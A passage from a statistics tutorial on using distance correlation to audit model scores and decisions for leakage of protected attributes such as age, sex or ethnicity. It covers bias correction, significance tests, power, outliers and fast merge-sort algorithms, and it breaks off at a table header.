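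In the equal-means example, the gap is 50 points, in one direction or the other, across a 0.4-wide range of thresholds. The integral is therefore 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.1, and with equal groups V² = 4 × 0.25² × 0.1 = 0.025. The distance variance of the group variable is 0.25. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw tabulate the centred distances for a variable with the same shape as the scores, and rescaling their values gives a distance variance of 0.0125 for the scores. So R² = 0.025 / √(0.25 × 0.0125) = 0.447, and R = 0.67.

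The ordinary covariance has a matching formula. A group's average score, for scores between 0 and 1, equals its approval rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. So

Cov(X, Y) = p(1−p) ∫ [a(t) − b(t)] dt.

Distance covariance squares the gap between the two groups' approval rates at each threshold before adding up the results, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel. Ordinary covariance adds the gaps without squaring them. In the example, it adds +50 points over one range of thresholds to −50 points over another range of the same length, and gets 0. If one group has the higher approval rate at every threshold, nothing cancels, and Pearson correlation will also reveal the leak.

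#### Reading V as a typical gap

When scores lie between 0 and 1, the integral is the average squared gap over all thresholds. Taking the square root of both sides gives V = 2p(1−p) × (root-mean-square gap). An auditor can divide V by 2p(1−p) to get a typical gap in approval rates, which is easier to explain to a lender or regulator than V or R. In the equal-means example, V is 0.158 and the typical gap is 0.316, or about 32 percentage points.

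This average gives equal weight to every threshold, including those the lender would never use. A 50-point gap only at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.61 adds 0.5² × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the integral, the same as a 5-point gap at every threshold from 0 to 1. If the lender's threshold is 0.605, the model with the 50-point gap is far worse, so an auditor who knows the threshold should also check the gap there.

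Replacing the scores with their ranks changes how V² weights the thresholds. If no two applicants have the same score, each threshold on the ranks corresponds to approving a particular share of applicants. V² then gives equal weight to approving the top 10%, the top 11% and so on, however closely the original scores are bunched.

You also can't tell much about a gap's source from its size. One group might score lower across the board, or its scores might be more spread out. The integral of squared gaps, without the multiplier, is called the Cramér distance, and *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) shows how to split it into one part due to a shift and another due to a difference in spread.

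#### More than two groups

Many protected attributes, such as ethnicity, have more than two categories. Coding three categories as 1, 2 and 3 would arbitrarily put the first and third twice as far apart as the first and second. Panda and colleagues instead give each group its own yes-or-no column, which puts every pair of different groups at the same distance. They show that V² is then a weighted sum of the energy distances between pairs of groups.

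If that common distance is 1, their formula can be rearranged into a simpler one:

V² = 2 Σ p_g² ∫ [a_g(t) − ā(t)]² dt,

where p_g is group g's share of applicants, a_g(t) is its approval rate at threshold t, and ā(t) is the approval rate for all applicants together. Each group's gap is measured against the overall rate and weighted by the square of the group's share. A group that makes up half the applicants has a weight of 0.25, and a group that makes up 5% has a weight of 0.0025. A model could treat a small group very differently from everyone else without raising V² much, so it is worth comparing each small group with the rest separately.

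### Yes-or-no decisions

Distance correlation finds nothing that Pearson correlation misses if an auditor has the lender's decisions but not its scores, because it equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation when both variables have only two values.

This follows from the threshold formula. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, every threshold between 0 and 1 separates the approved from the refused, so the gap in approval rates is Δ at each of them. Because the gap never changes sign, gaps at different thresholds cannot cancel. V² is 4p²(1−p)²Δ², the square of twice the ordinary covariance.

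To get R, let q be the overall approval rate. The distance variances are 4p²(1−p)² for the attribute and 4q²(1−q)² for the decision, so

R = |Δ| · √( p(1−p) / (q(1−q)) ).

R therefore depends on the size of the groups as well as the gap between them. The table holds the gap at 20 points and the overall approval rate at 50%:

| Minority share of applicants | Majority approved | Minority approved | R | R² |
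|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal groups) | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 52% | 32% | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 51% | 31% | 0.087 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 50.2% | 30.2% | 0.040 | 0.002 |

The minority group faces the same 20-point disadvantage in every row, but R falls from 0.20 to 0.04. In a more extreme case, a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses every member of a group that makes up 5% of them. The gap in approval rates is then 53 points, but R is only 0.23.

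R measures how closely the two variables are related across the whole population, and a decision that affects 1 applicant in 20 can account for only a little of the variation in decisions. This makes R a poor measure of how badly a model treats a small group. An auditor who set a maximum acceptable R of 0.1 would pass the lender in the third row and fail the one in the first. Pearson correlation has the same weakness here. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap is more informative than either coefficient.

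Drawing equal numbers of cases from each group would remove most of the effect. In the third row, it would raise R from 0.087 to 0.20. The result would then describe an artificial population, so the auditor should report that they rebalanced the sample.

For scores, making one group smaller can raise or lower R. In the equal-means example, R would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 if group B made up 5% of applicants, and fall to 0.22 if group A did. Each group's approval rate at each threshold is the same in all three cases. V is smaller in both unequal cases than in the equal one, but R also depends on how much scores vary across all applicants. When B is the small group, nearly everyone scores exactly 0.5, and group membership accounts for most of the little variation there is. R is therefore hard to compare between populations with different group proportions.

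Panda and colleagues prove that V², R² and the energy distance all give the same p-value in a permutation test with two groups, whatever the group sizes. Shuffling leaves the group sizes and the set of scores unchanged, so the three statistics differ only by constant multipliers and rank the shuffles in the same order.

### Normal distributions

Distance correlation also has nothing to add when the two variables follow a bivariate normal distribution, because a Pearson correlation of 0 then does imply independence. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* derives the exact formula that links R to the Pearson correlation ρ:

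R² = [ρ·arcsin(ρ) + √(1−ρ²) − ρ·arcsin(ρ/2) − √(4−ρ²) + 1] / [1 + π/3 − √3].

| Pearson correlation (ρ) | R | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two coefficients are close enough that someone used to Pearson correlation can read R in much the same way. Distance correlation also loses little sensitivity on such data. In the 2007 paper's simulations of weakly correlated pairs of five-dimensional normal variables, a permutation test based on distance covariance detected the dependence nearly as often as the likelihood ratio test, which is the best choice for that setting.

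Outside the normal case, no general formula converts one coefficient into the other. The Pearson correlation is 0 in both the five-age example and the equal-means example, but R is 0.516 in the first and 0.67 in the second. R can also be far below the Pearson correlation. Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 records, two variables each equal −1 or 1, at random and independently of each other, and that in the remaining record both equal 100. The Pearson correlation is 0.91, but R is only 0.19. Pearson correlation multiplies the deviations, so the extreme record contributes about 10,000 to a total in which the others mostly cancel. Distances grow more slowly than squared deviations, so that record has less influence on R, although R would also approach 1 if the record were much further out.

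In a large sample, an R well above the absolute Pearson correlation rules out a bivariate normal distribution. It also suggests that the trend in the scores may reverse, or their spread may change, as the sensitive variable changes. A plot of the scores against the sensitive variable will usually show which.

### What Pearson correlation does better

The most obvious advantage of Pearson correlation is that its sign shows direction, which distance correlation (R) cannot do. For an attribute with two values, the sign shows which group has the higher average score.

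The size of a Pearson correlation is also easier to interpret than that of a distance correlation. Its square is the share of the variance in scores that the best straight line accounts for. Multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of the scores and dividing by the standard deviation of age gives the slope of that line, which is the number of points that scores rise per year of age. Distance correlation has no equally simple meaning for most data. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve note in *Statistical Dependence* that Pearson correlation also works well for some data that are not normally distributed, but can be seriously misleading for distributions with heavy tails.

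Noise also affects the two coefficients differently. Adding independent random noise to a model's scores always moves a non-zero Pearson correlation closer to 0, because the noise increases the variance of the scores without changing their covariance with the sensitive variable. *The maximum distance covariance of bounded random vectors* (2023) points out that distance correlation, R, may rise even though noise can only make the scores less informative, because its denominator can shrink along with its numerator. The paper proposes dividing distance covariance by the largest value it could take, given the ranges of the two variables, and proves that adding independent noise never raises this ratio. An auditor assessing a lender that deliberately adds noise to its scores should therefore look at V as well as R.

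Pearson correlation also takes much less computation. It needs one pass through the data, whereas the original method for distance correlation compares every record with every other. For 100,000 applicants, each table of distances has 10 billion entries. Faster methods now exist for variables that are single numbers.

Pearson correlation's advantages don't help with a leak it can't detect, and calculating distance correlation as well takes little extra effort on a sample of moderate size. For a protected attribute with two values, a plot of the approval gap at each threshold also shows how the gap varies, which neither coefficient does.

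## How large must a value be to count as evidence of a leak?

A distance correlation is evidence of a leak only if it is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of the same size. The sample value is almost always positive, even if the model leaks nothing. Suppose 100 applicants fall into two equal groups and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If scores and groups are independent, the distance correlation will typically be about 0.13. With 1,000 applicants, it will typically be about 0.04.

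### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Statisticians call the result of the four-step calculation the plug-in estimate. It can't be negative, and random samples nearly always show some dependence, even between independent variables, so it is above zero on average.

The size of this bias follows from the averages of the centred distances. Let α = E|X − X′| and β = E|Y − Y′| be the average distances between two random people on each variable. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, note that the centred distance c_jk averages α/n for two different records and α/n − α for a record paired with itself. The same holds for d_jk with β in place of α. If X and Y are independent, the average of each product c_jk·d_jk is the product of the two averages. Adding up the cells gives:

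- The n diagonal cells contribute n · αβ(1 − 1/n)² = αβ(n − 1)²/n.
- The n(n − 1) other cells contribute n(n − 1) · αβ/n² = αβ(n − 1)/n.

The total is αβ(n − 1). Dividing by n² gives an average V² of αβ(n − 1)/n², or roughly αβ/n. With 100 records, 99% of the bias comes from the diagonal terms, which compare each record with itself.

Dividing by V(X)·V(Y), the square roots of the two distance variances, gives the approximate average of R² when there is no leak:

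E|X − X′| · E|Y − Y′| / (n · V(X) · V(Y)).

For two equal groups coded 0 and 1, the average distance is 1/2 and V(X) is also 1/2. For a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average distance is 1/3 and the distance variance is 2/45, so V(Y), its square root, is about 0.211. The result is (1/2 × 1/3)/(n × 1/2 × 0.211), or about 1.58/n.

| Records | Average R² with no leak | Square root of that average | R needed for p < 0.05 |
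|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0158 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.00158 | 0.04 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.000158 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

(The last column uses the chi-square approximation described below.)

The multiplier is 1 for two yes-or-no variables, whatever the group sizes, and 2.5 if age and score are both spread evenly over a range. The bias can easily mislead someone who compares samples of different sizes. If one hospital supplies 100 scans and another 10,000, the first will usually have a much higher plug-in R even if the model leaks nothing at either.

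Published work doesn't always correct for this. Lee and colleagues note that Huang and Liu (2024) used the plug-in estimate when they trained models for fairness.

### The bias-corrected estimate

Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, remove the bias with a different centring, which they call U-centring. It sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the divisors for the other cells. For j ≠ k,

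c̃_jk = a_jk − a_j·/(n − 2) − a_k·/(n − 2) + a_··/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where a_j· is the sum of record j's distances and a_·· is the sum of all the distances. The same operation on b_jk gives d̃_jk. The bias-corrected distance covariance is then

Σ c̃_jk·d̃_jk / (n(n − 3)), summed over all j ≠ k.

The bias-corrected estimate of the squared distance covariance, V², needs at least four records. Its average over random samples equals the population V², whether or not the variables are independent. Dividing the estimate by the square root of the product of the two bias-corrected distance variances gives a bias-corrected R², which can range from −1 to 1.

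The five applicants aged 20 to 60 show how much difference the correction can make. If they are a sample of five and not a whole population, the plug-in R² of 0.266 is no longer the right answer. In coded units, the age distances sum to 10 for the applicant aged 20, 10 for the applicant aged 60 and 40 overall. The U-centred age distance between these two is 4 − 10/3 − 10/3 + 40/12 = 0.67. Their U-centred score distance is 0 − 10/3 − 10/3 + 44/12 = −3, so their product is −2. Over all ten pairs of applicants the products add up to −4. Each pair fills two cells, so the bias-corrected distance covariance is −8/(5 × 2) = −0.8. The corrected distance variances are 1.067 for age and 3.6 for score, so

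bias-corrected R² = −0.8/√(1.067 × 3.6) = −0.41.

An estimate of a squared quantity can be negative, even though the quantity itself can't. If the estimate averages zero when there is no leak, it has to fall below zero in some samples to balance those where it is above. A negative value means that the sample shows less dependence than chance produces on average, not that the variables have an opposite kind of dependence.

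There are only 120 ways to assign the five scores to the five ages, so this is easy to check. The plug-in R² averages 0.418 over all of them, well above the observed 0.266. Five records are too few to detect this curve. If there were ten applicants of each age, all with that age's original score, the plug-in R² would still be 0.266, but the corrected value would be 0.24.

An auditor should report a negative estimate unchanged. Replacing negative values with zero would bring back some of the upward bias and distort any average over several samples. A negative estimate has no corrected R, because a negative number has no real square root.

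### The permutation test

The permutation test described earlier works unchanged for distance correlation. The auditor shuffles the sensitive variable w times and recomputes V² after each shuffle. When the sensitive variable has several columns, each shuffle must keep a person's values together. If b of the shuffled V² values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1). The added 1s count the real data as one of the possible arrangements. The algorithm in Shen, Panda and Vogelstein's *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) omits them, so its p-values can be slightly too small.

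The five applicants have only 120 possible arrangements, so the test can use all of them instead of random shuffles. The plug-in value is at least as large as the real one in 92 arrangements, including the real arrangement itself, so the p-value is 92/120 = 0.77. The choice of estimate matters in a sample this small. With the corrected estimate, the p-value is 1, because no arrangement gives a value lower than the real one, −0.41. In simulations by Shen and colleagues with samples of 20 to 200, the permutation test had almost the same power with and without the correction.

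The test's false-alarm rate also stays close to the chosen level when the data have heavy tails. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* applied the test to independent five-dimensional variables, some normal and some with very heavy tails, with the false-alarm rate set to 10%. With samples of 25 to 100 records and only 250 to 400 shuffles, the actual rate was always between 9.5% and 10.8%. The likelihood ratio test, which assumes normal data, gave false alarms 24% to 31% of the time on the heaviest-tailed data.

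More shuffles make the estimated p-value more precise. With 999 shuffles, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so an auditor who gets 0.045 should run more shuffles before drawing a conclusion.

### Faster approximations

Shuffling is slow on large samples, so statisticians have looked for formulas that give the p-value directly. This is difficult because the distribution of distance correlation between independent variables depends on how each variable is distributed.

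Shen and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. In large samples, n times the bias-corrected R² has an average of 0 and a variance of 2 under independence, whatever the variables. Only the shape of its distribution varies. They prove that, for small enough significance levels, no possible shape has a heavier upper tail than Z² − 1, where Z is a standard normal variable. Z² has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the test is

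p = P(Z² − 1 > n × bias-corrected R²).

At the 5% level, a corrected R² counts as evidence of a leak if it is above 2.84/n. For the 50 applicants with ten of each age, n times the corrected R² is about 12, and the p-value is about 0.0003.

The bound is exact in large samples when both variables have two values. Otherwise the test is conservative. In simulations at the 5% level, it gave false alarms 2% to 5% of the time. Shen and colleagues recommend the test for samples of at least 20 and significance levels of 5% or less. In the simulations, it had almost as much power as the permutation test when both variables were single numbers.

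An older alternative is the t-test by Székely and Rizzo, which they designed for variables with many dimensions. With ν = n(n − 3)/2 and R* for the bias-corrected R², the statistic is

T = √(ν − 1) · R*/√(1 − R*²).

If the two variables are independent and both have very many dimensions, T follows a Student t distribution with ν − 1 degrees of freedom. The proof assumes that the coordinates of each variable are interchangeable and have finite variance. In one example with 30 records and 30 dimensions per variable, R* was 0.044, T was 0.88 and the p-value was 0.19. The *energy* package for R includes the test, which returns the corrected *squared* distance correlation as its estimate (Rizzo and Szekely, manual page for *dcorT {energy}*).

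The t-test is a poor choice for auditing a single score because it treats n times R* as roughly normal. With one-dimensional data, n times R* has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, so a nominal 5% test on two yes-or-no variables gives false alarms about 6.8% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also compared the tests on blood measurements of 318 peptides, some of which might distinguish pancreatic cancer patients from other people. The permutation test gave 19 peptides a p-value below 0.05. Of the peptides that the chi-square test put below 0.05, 92% were among those 19, and of the rest, 98% were not. These percentages imply that the chi-square test put 12 of the 19 and only one other peptide below 0.05, which is consistent with it being conservative. Neither test shows that the 19 peptides are related to cancer, because about 16 of 318 would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. An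 audit that checks many sensitive variables has the same problem. With 20 independent checks and no leaks, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%, so the auditor should use a stricter threshold for each check.

### Significance is not size

A p-value depends on both sample size and the size of the leak. The table shows this for yes-or-no decisions, with two groups of equal size and an overall approval rate of 50%. In that case, R equals the gap in approval rates between the groups.

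| Applicants | Smallest observed gap with p < 0.05 | True gap that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 1,000 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 points | 0.28 points |

An audit of a million applicants will usually find a statistically significant leak if one group's approval rate is 0.3 percentage points lower, which few people would consider serious. An audit of 100 will miss a 20-point gap about half the time. Unequal group sizes make a gap even harder to detect. In the earlier example where a minority made up 5% of applicants, a 20-point gap gave an R of 0.087. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,000 applicants, compared with about 200 for equal groups.

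An audit should report the bias-corrected estimate, an interval around it, the p-value, and the smallest leak that the audit could reliably have detected.

For a confidence interval, Székely and Rizzo suggest the jackknife, which recomputes R with each record left out in turn and uses the spread of the results to estimate a standard error. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is a reasonable 95% interval when the leak is clearly above zero. The interval is unreliable close to zero because the estimate is far from normally distributed there. The problem with the ordinary bootstrap is that resampling records with replacement produces duplicates, which match on both variables and so look like dependence.

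The smallest detectable leak matters most when the result is not significant. An auditor can find it by simulation, using a method from Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. The auditor chooses a distribution in which the variables are dependent, draws a sample of the audit's size, runs the test, and repeats this many times. The share of samples with a significant result is the test's power. To make the simulation realistic, the auditor can shuffle the group labels in the real data, lower one group's scores by a fixed amount, and increase that amount until the test detects it 80% of the time. The auditor can then report, for example, that the test found no significant leak but would probably have found a gap of 9 points, which is much more informative than reporting only that it found no significant leak.

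### Why there is no universal cut-off

A fixed threshold such as "R below 0.1 is acceptable" does not work for the plug-in estimate, because an R of 0.13 is ordinary for 100 records with no leak but is overwhelming evidence of a leak for 10,000 records.

Even after the bias is corrected, equal values of R can describe very different relationships. In the five-age population, age determines the score exactly and R is 0.516. If age and score instead followed a bivariate normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.57, R would be about the same, but age would account for only about a third of the variance in scores. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence*, call a measure equitable if it gives similar values to equally noisy relationships of different shapes. They point out that most measures of dependence were designed for other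 purposes and are not very equitable. A measure can be excellent at detecting leaks and still rank them badly, for example by giving a higher value to a noisy straight line than to a nearly perfect wave.

R also changes with group sizes and with the scale of the scores, and the harm from a given leak depends on how the lender uses the scores. If an auditor needs a limit, it is better to set it on something with practical consequences, such as the largest acceptable gap in approval rates, and then calculate the corresponding R for the population being audited.

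### Outputs with many dimensions

Some audits test an embedding, the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model uses internally to represent an input. For embeddings, the plug-in estimate is almost useless as a measure of how strong the dependence is. Székely and Rizzo prove that for independent normal variables and a fixed number of records, it approaches 1 as both variables gain dimensions. This happens because different records are all about equally far apart in a high-dimensional space, so the diagonal cells dominate both tables of distances. In their example with 30 records and 1,024 independent dimensions on each side, the plug-in value was above 0.99 and the corrected value was 0.05.

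By contrast, the population distance correlation between a low-dimensional and a high-dimensional variable is close to 0, according to *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017). The R between an embedding and a person's age may therefore be tiny even if the embedding reveals age.

Bias correction also doesn't help a test find weak leaks. Reddi and colleagues dispute a claim in a 2014 tutorial by Székely that the test's power is very good, especially in high dimensions. They argue that the power measured in a simulation depends on how the simulated leak changes as dimensions are added. If every new dimension carries some of the signal, the total signal grows, and the test may seem to keep its power. They consider it fairer to hold mutual information constant, which is a measure of how much one variable reveals about the other.

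In their experiment, the variables were normal and only a fixed number of pairs of coordinates, four or eight, were correlated. As they added unrelated coordinates, the test lost power, and it lost just as much with the corrected estimate as with the plug-in one. The unrelated coordinates add noise to every distance and obscure the effect of the correlated ones. An embedding that stores age in a handful of its coordinates could have the same problem, so a non-significant result for a whole embedding is weak evidence that it doesn't leak. Testing the model's final score avoids this extra noise, but only shows whether the score leaks.

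### Outliers and repeated records

In *Discussion of "Robust Distance Covariance"*, Hallin, La Vecchia and colleagues (2025) write that the effect of outliers on distance covariance was largely unexplored before the work of Leyder and colleagues. Leyder's group found that the influence function of distance correlation is bounded, so a tiny share of contamination in a very large population can have only a limited effect. But they also found that the breakdown value is zero, which means that even one record can push R close to 1 if it is extreme enough.

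A single extreme record can also produce a small p-value in a permutation test. Suppose one corrupted record has an enormous value for both income and score. With 100 records, only about 1 in 100 shuffles will pair those values again, so the p-value will be about 0.01 even if the other 99 records show no leak. Leyder and colleagues propose a more robust version of distance correlation that transforms the data first, and recommend comparing it with the ordinary one. If the two disagree, a few extreme records may be responsible.

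The jackknife can help find influential observations. Székely and Rizzo used it on data from 100 US cities, comparing crime rate with population, density and racial composition taken together. Philadelphia was unusually influential because it had a low crime rate but was high on the other three measures. It did not look unusual in ordinary plots of the data.

A more common error is to treat related records as independent. All the tests above assume that each record is a separate draw from the population, but a medical dataset often contains several scans per patient. Suppose an auditor tests for a leak of sex using ten scans from each of 100 patients, and the model gives all of a patient's scans the same score. The dataset has 1,000 rows but only 100 independent observations. If the auditor shuffles the rows separately, the test will compare the observed value with what chance produces among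 1,000 people. With equal numbers of men and women and no leak, it will report a significant result at the 5% level about 90% of the time.

The solution is to shuffle labels between patients instead of between scans, so that all ten scans from one patient receive the same new label. Averaging each patient's scores first also works, but it can hide a leak that affects only the spread of those scores.

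Outputs recorded over time need similar care because neighbouring values tend to resemble each other. Székely and Rizzo adapt their t-test to this case by drawing many short stretches at random from the two series and treating each stretch as one high-dimensional record. The method requires both series to behave the same way throughout. In their simulations with unrelated series, the false-alarm rate was correct except when the stretches' combined length was large relative to the whole series, which made them overlap heavily.

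## What does it cost on large samples, and how can the cost be cut?

The original calculation compares every record with every other, so ten times as many records take a hundred times as much work. Most audits can avoid this, because a faster method gives the exact result when the score and the sensitive variable are both single numbers. It handles a million records in a few seconds. If the output is several numbers, such as the probabilities from an image classifier, an auditor with a large sample has to wait longer or accept an approximation.

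### Counting the work

With n records, each variable has a table of n² distances, and a computer normally uses 8 bytes for each one.

| Records | Distances per variable | Memory for one table |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 8 MB |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.8 GB |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 80 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 8 TB |

The calculation needs two such tables, so memory often runs out first. Tsagris and Papadakis (2025), in *Fast and light-weight energy statistics using the R package estats*, timed the *energy* package on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. With two-dimensional variables, the calculation took 33 seconds for 10,000 records and 322 seconds for 15,000. The number of pairs grew only by a factor of 2.25, so the laptop was probably already short of memory. At 20,000 records the package stopped with an error.

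A permutation test repeats the calculation for every shuffle. *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation* (Chaudhuri and Hu, 2018) reports 9.5 seconds for one direct calculation with 16,384 records. At that speed, 1,000 shuffles would take about 158 minutes.

Much of that work is unnecessary. As Ramos-Carreño and Torrecilla (2023), in *dcor*, point out, shuffling only changes the order of the distances, so a program needs to compute them once. The distance variances don't change at all. The centring offers another saving. The centred age distances c_jk average zero along every row and column, so

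Σ c_jk·d_jk = Σ c_jk·b_jk,

where b_jk is the raw score distance and d_jk the centred one. An auditor can therefore centre the age distances once, leave the score distances as they are, and compute only this sum for each shuffle. Several processor cores can also work on different shuffles at the same time. But each shuffle still takes n² multiplications, unless the auditor uses the chi-square test and skips the shuffling.

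### The shortcut for two single numbers

Multiplying out the centred distances gives a formula with three sums:

V² = D/n² − (2/n³) Σ a_j·b_j + AB/n⁴.

Here a_j and b_j are the sums of record j's distances on each variable, A and B are the totals of those sums, and D = Σ |x_j − x_k|·|y_j − y_k| over all pairs of records. The bias-corrected estimate uses the same sums with different divisors:

D/(n(n−3)) − 2Σ a_j·b_j/(n(n−2)(n−3)) + AB/(n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)).

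*Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* showed that an algorithm can compute all three sums without visiting every pair, in time proportional to n log n and with memory proportional to n. Chaudhuri and Hu later found a simpler and faster algorithm, consisting mainly of two sorts.

Sorting makes the row sums easy. If x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and s_i is the cumulative sum of the first i values, then

a_i = (2i − n)·x_i + s_n − 2s_i.

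For the five applicants with coded ages −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, this gives −3 × (−2) + 0 − 2 × (−2) = 10 for the youngest, which matches the sum of that applicant's distances in the worked example.

D is harder because it depends on both variables at once. With the records in order of age, x_i − x_j is never negative when j comes before i, so only the sign of the score difference is in doubt. Let T be the sum of (x_i − x_j)(y_i − y_j) over the pairs in which the earlier record also has the lower score. Then

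D = 4T − 2n Σ (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The last sum takes one pass through the data.

A merge sort can find T while it sorts the scores. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by score, and merges the two. Everyone in the first half is at least as young as everyone in the second. When the merge reaches a record from the second half, the records it has already taken from the first half are the ones with lower or equal scores. The program doesn't need to look at them individually, because

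Σ_j (x − x_j)(y − y_j) = k·x·y − x·Σy_j − y·Σx_j + Σx_j·y_j,

where k is the number of records already taken from the first half. Four running totals are enough. The halves are themselves sorted by splitting and merging, so each pair of records meets in exactly one merge.

```
function row_sums(v):
    sort v, and let s be the cumulative sums of the sorted values
    for i = 1 to n:  r[i] = (2i - n)*v[i] + s[n] - 2*s[i]
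    return r in the original order of the records

function merge_count(L):       # L arrives in order of x, leaves in order of y
    if L has one record: return L
    P = merge_count(first half of L)
    Q = merge_count(second half of L)
    k = sx = sy = sxy = 0;  M = empty list
    while P or Q has records left:
        if Q is empty, or P is not empty and P's next y <= Q's next y:
            move the next record (x, y) from P to M
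            k += 1;  sx += x;  sy += y;  sxy += x*y
        else:
            move the next record (x, y) from Q to M
            T += k*x*y - x*sy - y*sx + sxy
    return M

T = 0
merge_count(records in order of x)
a = row_sums(x);  b = row_sums(y)
D = 4*T - 2*n*sum((x - mean(x)) * (y - mean(y)))
V2 = D/n^2 - 2*sum(a*b)/n^3 + sum(a)*sum(b)/n^4
```

For the five applicants, T is 21 and the covariance term is 0, so D = 84. The sum of a_j·b_j is 358, and the totals A and B are 40 and 44. The result is 84/25 − 716/125 + 1,760/625 = 0.448, the same as before.

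The distance variances, which R also needs, don't require a merge. When both variables are X, D is just 2n Σ (x_i − x̄)².

The table gives the seconds each of three methods took for one calculation when Chaudhuri and Hu compared them on a computer with 16 GB of memory. The tree method is from *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*. The merge-sort times are for Chaudhuri and Hu's faster version, which sorts small groups of records by a different method before merging.

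| Records | Direct | Tree method | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 16,384 | 9.5 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 65,536 | out of memory | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 1,048,576 | out of memory | 45 | 4.0 |
| 4,194,304 | out of memory | 219 | 20 |

In a permutation test, the row sums and the order of the ages stay the same, so only the merge sort needs repeating. At these speeds, 1,000 shuffles would take under half a minute for 16,384 records and a little over an hour for a million. The shortcut may not help with a few hundred records, since the direct method was faster than the tree method up to 256 records in the 2014 paper's timings.

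Most audits of one score against one numerical attribute can use the shortcut. Repeated values are common in such data, since many applicants have the same age in years. Chaudhuri and Hu note that the tree method implicitly assumes no repeated values, while their method allows them. In the pseudocode above, a pair with equal ages or equal scores adds zero to T, so the order of the two records doesn't matter.

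### Categorical attributes

The same shortcut works for a yes-or-no attribute coded as 0 and 1, because the code is a single number. A simpler method also works, and it extends to attributes with more than two categories.

It uses the connection between distance covariance and energy distance. For m scores in increasing order, the sum of the distances between them, counting each pair once, is

S = Σ (2i − m − 1)·y_i.

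For two groups, the auditor computes S for group A, for group B and for everyone together. The sum of the distances between members of different groups is then S_all − S_A − S_B. Dividing these sums by the right numbers of pairs gives the average distances within and between groups:

- D_AB = (S_all − S_A − S_B)/(n_A·n_B)
- D_AA = 2S_A/n_A²
- D_BB = 2S_B/n_B²

These go straight into the earlier formula V² = 2p²(1−p)²(2D_AB − D_AA − D_BB).

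With more than two groups, if every pair of different groups is at distance 1, the earlier formula for several groups becomes

V² = Σ p_g² · (2D_g,all − D_gg − D_all).

D_g,all is the average distance between a score in group g and a score from the whole sample, and D_all is the average distance between any two scores. We can calculate both from the row sums that the shortcut gives. The calculation needs one sort and a few passes through the sorted list, regardless of the number of groups.

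Shuffling the group labels doesn't change the order of the scores, so the scores need to be sorted only once. Tsagris and Papadakis used these sums to compare two groups with 999 shuffles. At a sample size of 10,000, their program took 2 seconds and the *energy* package took 713. At 15,000, *energy* took 516 seconds for four shuffles, so 999 would have taken more than a day. Their own program took about 10 seconds at 50,000.

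### Outputs with several numbers

Sorting can't be applied directly to outputs with several numbers, because points in several dimensions have no single order. An auditor could test each number separately with the fast method, but this can miss a leak that exists only in the combination. Suppose a model returns two yes-or-no answers. The first is a fair coin toss, and the second matches the first if the person is over 40 and differs otherwise. Each answer is independent of age, but the two together show whether the person is over 40.

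#### Computing distances in blocks

The three-sum formula needs the row sums and running totals, but not the full tables. A program can therefore compute the distances one row or block at a time, add them to the totals and discard them. The result is exact, so the test loses no power and has no extra bias. For 20,000 records with ten numbers on each side, Tsagris and Papadakis calculate that this cuts memory use from 6.4 GB to 3.5 MB.

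Computing the distances in blocks doesn't change how many there are, and in tests the time still grew roughly with the square of the sample size. One calculation for 50,000 records took 34 seconds with two dimensions per variable and 52 seconds with twenty. At those rates, 999 shuffles would take between 9 and 15 hours.

#### Random projections

Huang and Huo (2017), in *A Statistically and Numerically Efficient Independence Test based on Random Projections*, reduce each variable to a single number so that the fast method applies. Their procedure is:

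1. Choose a random direction for each variable, and record how far each point lies along it.
2. Compute the bias-corrected V² of the two resulting lists of numbers with the fast method.
3. Multiply by a constant that makes up for the shortening of distances. For a variable with p dimensions, the constant is √π·Γ((p+1)/2)/Γ(p/2), where Γ is the gamma function. It equals 1 when p = 1.
4. Repeat with K pairs of directions and average the results.

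Averaged over all possible directions, this gives exactly the bias-corrected V² of the original data, so projections add no bias, but they do add noise proportional to 1/√K. Computing time grows as K·n log n. With ten dimensions per variable and K = 50, projections were slower than the direct method at 2,000 records but faster at 8,000, taking 1.8 seconds instead of 7.2.

The loss of power can be severe when only a few dimensions carry the leak. Huang and Huo tested this with 2,000 records, 50 projections and variables in which only five pairs of coordinates were related:

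| Dimensions of each variable | Power with projections |
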